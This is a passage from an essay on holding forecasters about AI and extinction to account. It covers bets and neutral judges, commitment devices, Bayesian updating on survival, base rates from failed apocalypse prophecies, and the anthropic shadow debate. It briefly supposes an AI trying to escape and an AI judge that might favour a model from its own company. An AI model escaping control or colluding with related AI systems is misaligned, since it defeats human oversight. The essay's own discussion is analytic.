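Another doubter was the judge of his own bet and conceded it early. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own that Litt considered as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, which made sense only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026, although AI had not yet succeeded, because he expected it to do so very soon.

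Most people would find it harder to rule against themselves, and the cases suggest some rules for those who want someone else to do it:

1. Both sides accept the judge before the question opens, and name a reserve.
2. They pay the judge the same fee whatever the ruling. In a debate on the origin of COVID-19 with $100,000 at stake on each side, which *Practically-A-Book Review* describes, two outside judges with relevant training each got $5,000 from the contestants for about 100 hours of work.
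3. The judge answers a few made-up borderline cases in writing at the start.
4. The judge rules by a fixed date, gives reasons, and may say "unclear" only if the terms say what happens then.

AI models can also serve as inexpensive judges. *Hurtling through 2026*, which checked a list of forecasts halfway through the year, used two models to judge whether AI could yet write a text adventure as good as a named favourite. Both judged that it couldn't. This is fine for computer games, but Carl might reasonably object to a model judging whether an AI tried to escape if the same company built both.

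Publicity can influence a ruling too. *Open Thread 446*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a two-year bet on whether new evidence would turn superforecasters towards the laboratory leak theory. The author kept the terms secret to avoid biasing the result, and won $250,000. Dora could keep her terms secret and still have the benefits of a public record by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of her commitment, a short code that changes if anybody alters the text. She would release the text after the ruling.

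### How commitments fail

Definitions shift most easily when the words describe an impression, such as "general intelligence" or "crash". In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) avoided this by using companies' published revenues, for example whether Nvidia's data centre revenue would fall below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. They also stated their probabilities, about 25% and 4%. When there are no written terms, Aaronson suggests asking what one would have made of the latest news twenty years ago. This exercise only works if one answers honestly.

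A question can resolve too late to help anyone who has to act. Caplan and Karnofsky will have to wait until 2044 unless the economy changes dramatically before then. They could add a question about whether production in 2029 is on pace to quadruple by 2044. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of 7.2% a year, which would make production 41% higher in 2029 than in 2024, compared with 16% higher at 3% growth. A "no" would count only slightly against Karnofsky, because he may expect the change to come suddenly and late.

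Some commitments depend on a condition that may never occur. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is a market on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky will admit that he was wrong about doom. It takes effect only if advanced AI earns a larger share of world income than human workers do. If this takes 40 years, the market will test nobody until then. Carl's commitment includes a replacement question for this reason. Setting a date when the promise lapses if the condition is still unmet would also stop people from taking credit for it indefinitely.

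Authors can quietly delete a forecast that embarrasses them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) deals with this by keeping archived copies of its sources, and a grading rule and history of changes for each forecast. But a stranger's grading rule can differ from what the speaker meant. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The ledger marked him wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't show whether people or machines were better at reading scans. Forecasters can avoid this mismatch by writing their own criteria.

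The hardest failure to fix is that nothing happens to someone who refuses to update. The Manifold question carefully defines what would count as an admission by Yudkowsky. He would have to refer publicly and unambiguously to his earlier predictions within two years. But other people wrote these criteria, and he hasn't promised anything. Traders put the chance that he would meet them at 46%.

Dora could leave $1,000 with her judge, who would return it once she published either the promised estimate or her reasons for departing from it. She should have the second option because the way an event happens can change what it implies. Litt had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. By the time he conceded, he thought this was definitely untrue, because the models were making up for missing human skills with superhuman knowledge. If he had promised a large update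 based on the old assumption, he would have had good grounds for a smaller one. The deposit would at least prevent Dora from saying nothing, though it can't make her sincere, since she could publish 0.5% and go on believing 0.1%.

### Whether testable forecasts are rewarded

When Pinker took up Rees's bet, he argued that people see pessimists as "serious and responsible" and optimists as complacent. If so, a vague warning is a safe way to look wise. Aaronson found that vague scepticism is safe among other audiences. Both sides take a risk when they make specific claims.

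Suppose Dora is perfectly calibrated and publishes 20 independent forecasts a year, each with 90% confidence. She should get about two wrong, and has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one wrong. If journalists quote only her misses, she will look foolish nearly every year. A critic who says only that the field is full of hype avoids this because he has made no forecast that can be graded. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts and found only one correct, but it picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably among the least likely to come true.

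A forecast that misses can also be informative. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades both enthusiasts and sceptics, includes someone who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Problem in 2025. None did, which gives a Brier penalty of 0.36. But Navier–Stokes was solved the following September, so a reader who had taken the forecast seriously would have been better prepared than one who had dismissed it.

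Famous people can ignore offers to bet on their predictions. In 2022 Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk to bet on his claims about AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Two years later Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him another bet in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor raised the stake to $10 million. Musk doesn't seem to have accepted either bet, and newspapers still quote his forecasts.

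Careful forecasters do get some reward, mostly from smaller audiences that like careful forecasting. Litt's concession earned him a friendly interview. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher at METR revised a set of forecasts for 2026 ten months before they were due, and the title alone probably made some readers trust the next set more. The roboticist Rodney Brooks scores his own predictions publicly every year, as in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). Marcus had 50,000 subscribers when he published his list of forecasts for 2025, though it is hard to know how many came for the forecasts rather than the criticism.

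The journalist Kelsey Piper (2025), in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, reviewed predictions for that year and found that those based on liking or disliking AI had done very badly. People who hate AI tend to assume it doesn't work. These predictions presumably keep their audience anyway, because readers who share the feeling don't check them.

Editors and conference organisers could change this with fairly little effort, since they decide whom to publish or invite to speak. An editor who commissions essays from Dora and Carl could ask each for a commitment like the ones above and print it beside the essay. If one of them declined, the editor could print the blank form in its place.

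## How much survival and past false alarms count as evidence

When a commitment about extinction comes due, the only result anyone can observe is that humanity is still here. Doubters often count this as evidence for their view, and add that people have predicted the end many times and have always been wrong. Concerned forecasters reply that nobody would have been alive to observe any other result.

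### What a quiet year shows

Suppose Carl puts the risk of extinction at 10% each year and Dora puts it at 0.1%. Carl therefore gives a year of survival a 90% chance and Dora gives it 99.9%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.999, or about 0.90. After one year of survival, a reader who had trusted them equally should give Carl 47% of the weight and Dora 53%.

| Years survived | Likelihood ratio | Weight on Carl, from 50% |
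|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 26% |
| 29 | 0.05 | 5% |

At these rates, survival takes about 29 years to favour Dora by twenty to one. The reader's forecast also changes slowly. She averaged the two views to get a 5.05% risk for the first year, and after surviving it she should expect 4.8% for the second.

Survival is even less useful for telling low forecasts apart. If Dora puts the annual risk at 0.1% and Grilo puts it at one in ten million, humanity would have to survive about 3,000 years for the evidence to favour Grilo's forecast by twenty to one.

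A forecast that puts most of the risk in a short period is easier to test. If Carl instead gives a 50% chance of extinction within three years, surviving those years cuts his weight from a half to a third. If he gives 95%, survival favours Dora by twenty to one after three years instead of 29. If he moves the deadline each time it passes, his weight keeps falling. Three successive forecasts of 50%, each for the next three years, would leave him with about 11%.

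### Risks that rise, and forecasts with conditions

Many concerned forecasters expect the risk to grow as AI improves. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander compares them to a doctor whose patient is trying an untested drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each time the patient is fine. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander thinks critics of a California AI safety bill made the same mistake when they pointed out that earlier, smaller models had turned out to be harmless.

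Suppose Carl puts the risk at 1% this year and expects it to double every year. If humanity survives the first three years, he still has 48% of the weight, compared with 42% if he had said 10% a year. But his forecast for the sixth year is 32%, and if humanity survives that year too, his weight falls to 33%, compared with 35% for a constant 10%. A rising forecast is therefore testable if Carl publishes every year's number at the start. If he says only that the danger is growing, he can keep postponing the steep rise by a few years.

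Conditions make a forecast harder to test. Christiano's 50% forecast over three years, for example, applies only if developers build AI as fast as they can. Suppose Carl puts the risk over three years at 50% if companies race and 10% if they are careful, while Dora says 0.3% in both cases. Three years of survival would have a likelihood ratio, Carl's forecast to Dora's, of 0.50 if the companies raced but 0.90 if they were careful. If nobody defines racing in advance, Carl can decide in 2029 that the companies must have been careful because everyone survived.

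He could prevent this by giving a number for each case and having a judge rule every year on which one applies, perhaps based on how many months companies spent testing each model before release. An overall forecast would help too, because it counts whether or not the condition is met.

### The argument from failed prophecies

The simplest version of the argument is that many people have predicted the end of the world and all were wrong, so people who predict it now are wrong too. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post about answering critics of AI safety, calls this a valid but weak induction. A weaker version, which Alexander answers in another post on Astral Codex Ten, is that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe. He compares this to reasoning that because somebody was once wrong to say that halibut aren't fish, AI must be a fish.

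The argument is much stronger if it relies on a pattern instead of one example. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor traces popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation back to the First World War. People feared bombing from the air, then radioactive fallout, famine, the exhaustion of metals and fuel, nuclear winter, and a planet too hot to live on. He says the public usually waits twenty or thirty years for a predicted apocalypse, then loses interest without anyone admitting a mistake.

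Some researchers have counted such predictions. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, studied forecasts of climate catastrophe. They found 79 going back to 1970, of which 48 had passed their dates by the end of 2020, according to Labroots (2021). The world did not end on any of those dates. A simple way to turn this into a base rate is Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of success after s successes in n attempts as

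(s + 1) / (n + 2)

None of the 48 earlier predictions of apocalypse came true, so Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1/50, or 2%, chance of coming true. A reader who knew nothing about AI except that someone had predicted an apocalypse might reasonably start with that estimate.

But the 48 predictions were not independent, since many of them were about the same warming. If they amount to only five separate predictions, the rule gives 1/7, or 14%. The rule also assumes that, before seeing any results, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, which favors the people making the predictions.

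Landau-Taylor's explanation for the past false alarms may matter more than how many there were. He thinks there is a huge audience for stories of technological doom, so people will keep supplying them whether or not the danger is real. Suppose a prominent movement warning of AI extinction had a 90% chance of appearing if AI is going to kill everyone and a 60% chance if it isn't. A reader who put the risk at 1% before learning of the movement should then raise that estimate only to about 1.5%. This is a good reason not to be alarmed just because other people are, but Landau-Taylor still wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits. He objects that AI forecasters show that a disaster is possible and then claim, without enough evidence, that it is close.

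### How confident were the prophets?

Alexander suggests that forecasters should lose trust in proportion to their confidence, because counting every failed prophecy as one mistake treats a 2% forecast the same as a 90% one. Suppose a reader is equally inclined to believe a forecaster and a friend who sees almost no risk. If the forecaster gives a disaster a 90% chance in each of three periods and nothing happens, the odds against her become a thousand to one. If she says 2% each time, the reader's probability that she is right only falls from 50% to 48.5%.

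The same calculation applies to the 48 failed climate predictions. If they had been independent and each had a 10% chance of coming true, the chance of them all failing would have been only 0.6%. At 2% each, it would have been 38%. So the record is strong evidence against giving such predictions a 10% chance, but hardly any evidence against giving them 2%.

The best-known failures probably also make forecasters look more confident than they were. Rode and Fischbeck found that apocalyptic forecasts had a smaller online presence if they mentioned uncertainty, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. Landau-Taylor complains that careful writers describe only possible scenarios and so can never be publicly wrong, and he gives *AI 2027* as an example. Its authors later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and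 that their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032. That forecast is coherent, but most people who remember the title will think it failed if nothing dramatic happens in 2027.

### Choosing the comparison

A base rate depends on which earlier cases someone counts. Dora might count technologies that people feared needlessly, while Carl, who worries about humans meeting something more capable than themselves, might count the large animals that died out after human hunters arrived. Alexander lists tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin as dangers that people underestimated. He argues that anyone who cites false alarms as a reason for calm should first show that they outnumber ignored warnings, and he doubts that anyone has.

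Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* were real dangers that people had failed to act on. The agency was looking for such cases, as the title of its report suggests, so they can't show how often warnings are right. A list of moral panics has the opposite bias because it selects for false alarms.

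Another approach is to count disasters instead of predictions. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which is about 2% a year, or roughly 18% over ten years. For events that killed 10%, the rate is about 0.2% a year, or roughly 2% over ten years. All 11 events were epidemics, wars or famines, so we can infer little about AI from these rates, but they do show that a very large survivable catastrophe is plausible.

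Some failed predictions of doom correctly warned of a lesser harm. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did destroy much of London, Dresden and Tokyo in that war, but civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Someone who ignored Baldwin on the grounds that prophets of doom are always wrong would have been badly unprepared for the bombing of 1940, though someone who took him literally would have seen no point in planning for life after the war.

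Landau-Taylor's list also includes dangers that people dealt with. He notes that rich countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. As with Y2K, successful warnings like these would count as failures in a simple tally. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten says that people who deny climate change already cite the ozone layer as a false alarm.

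### Could a true prophecy ever appear in the record?

Concerned forecasters have another reply, which applies only to extinction. Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure". If one had come true, nobody would be here to record it. This is an example of an *observation selection effect*, in which the conditions needed for someone to observe anything also limit what they can observe. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* gives this as a reason not to feel reassured by past false alarms.

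Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the effect could be. Suppose a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 do, and people survive on 50 of them. Geologists on the 550 planets that still have people will find an eruption on only 50, or one in eleven. In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with a disaster in their past is

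PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true chance is 50%, which is 5.5 times what the geologists find. The gap grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Ćirković and colleagues apply this to a 1983 argument by Piet Hut and Martin Rees, the astronomer who later bet against Pinker. Hut and Rees argued that particle accelerators were safe because natural cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if the rays had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it. Their paper is mostly about natural disasters, and they say that ancient history is generally little help in judging dangers that people create.

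### What is wrong with the shadow

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the selection effect makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. The calculation above starts with a known risk and works out what survivors will find, whereas survivors have to infer the risk from what they find and from the fact that they survived.

For example, suppose a geologist finds one eruption in the last eleven million years. The chance of an eruption in each million years was either one in two or one in eleven. As before, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

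| Evidence | Which risk it favours | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| People survived all eleven periods | One in eleven | 281 to 1 |
| Given that, there was one eruption | 50% | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | One in eleven | 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors tend to see few eruptions, which is why the second row favours the higher risk. But survival itself, the first row, was much more likely if the risk was low. Together, the two effects give 72 to 1, the same ratio the geologist would get if eruptions were harmless and she simply counted them. Thomas calls leaving out the first row a form of *base-rate neglect*.

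The selection effect seems plausible partly because of a familiar comparison. If Sarah fishes with a net with six-inch holes, catching only big fish is no evidence about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas points out that this depends on why she has that net. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, the fact that people are here to study the past is evidence that the past was fairly safe.

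He also imagines Jill, a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen an eruption kill everyone on Earth, so not having seen one clearly suggests that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change what either believes about volcanoes. If every eruption were fatal, a long history without one would be like a thousand coin tosses all landing tails, and Jack should conclude that the risk is close to zero.

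Thomas's argument is open to challenge because philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. One principle tells people to reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever exists. Another gives extra weight to possible worlds with more people in them. Discussing the paper under Rose's (2024) post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a commenter called Trammell tested both principles on a world that lasts at most two years, where the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After one year of survival, both principles lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%, as ordinary updating does.

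Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found an exception. If there are two such planets, the first principle lowers the probability only to 38.5%. He thinks the difference would never be very large unless people compared themselves only with others living equally late in history. Trammell doubts that anyone has defended a principle under which survival would be no evidence at all. Alexander still thought the effect might exist for someone who accepts strange rules about whom to count.

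Survival therefore remains evidence against a high risk. On Thomas's account, which seems right, the one-year ratio of 0.90 between Carl and Dora needs no correction, and Finnveden's exception would weaken it only slightly. A concerned forecaster can't dismiss a long quiet period by saying that only survivors would see it.

But survival is evidence only about dangers that were present at the time. Thomas cites a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall based on the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk of natural extinction is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. Nearly all of those years passed without computers, so surviving them is not evidence about the risk from AI. Surviving the Cold War is likewise evidence about nuclear weapons, not AI.

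For AI, the relevant period is very short. ChatGPT came out four years ago. If a forecaster had started with the same weight as Dora and put the risk at 10% in every year since then, our survival would have lowered that forecaster's weight only from 50% to 40%. A forecaster who thinks that no AI has yet been capable of killing everyone would have lost no weight, but should say which year the risk begins.
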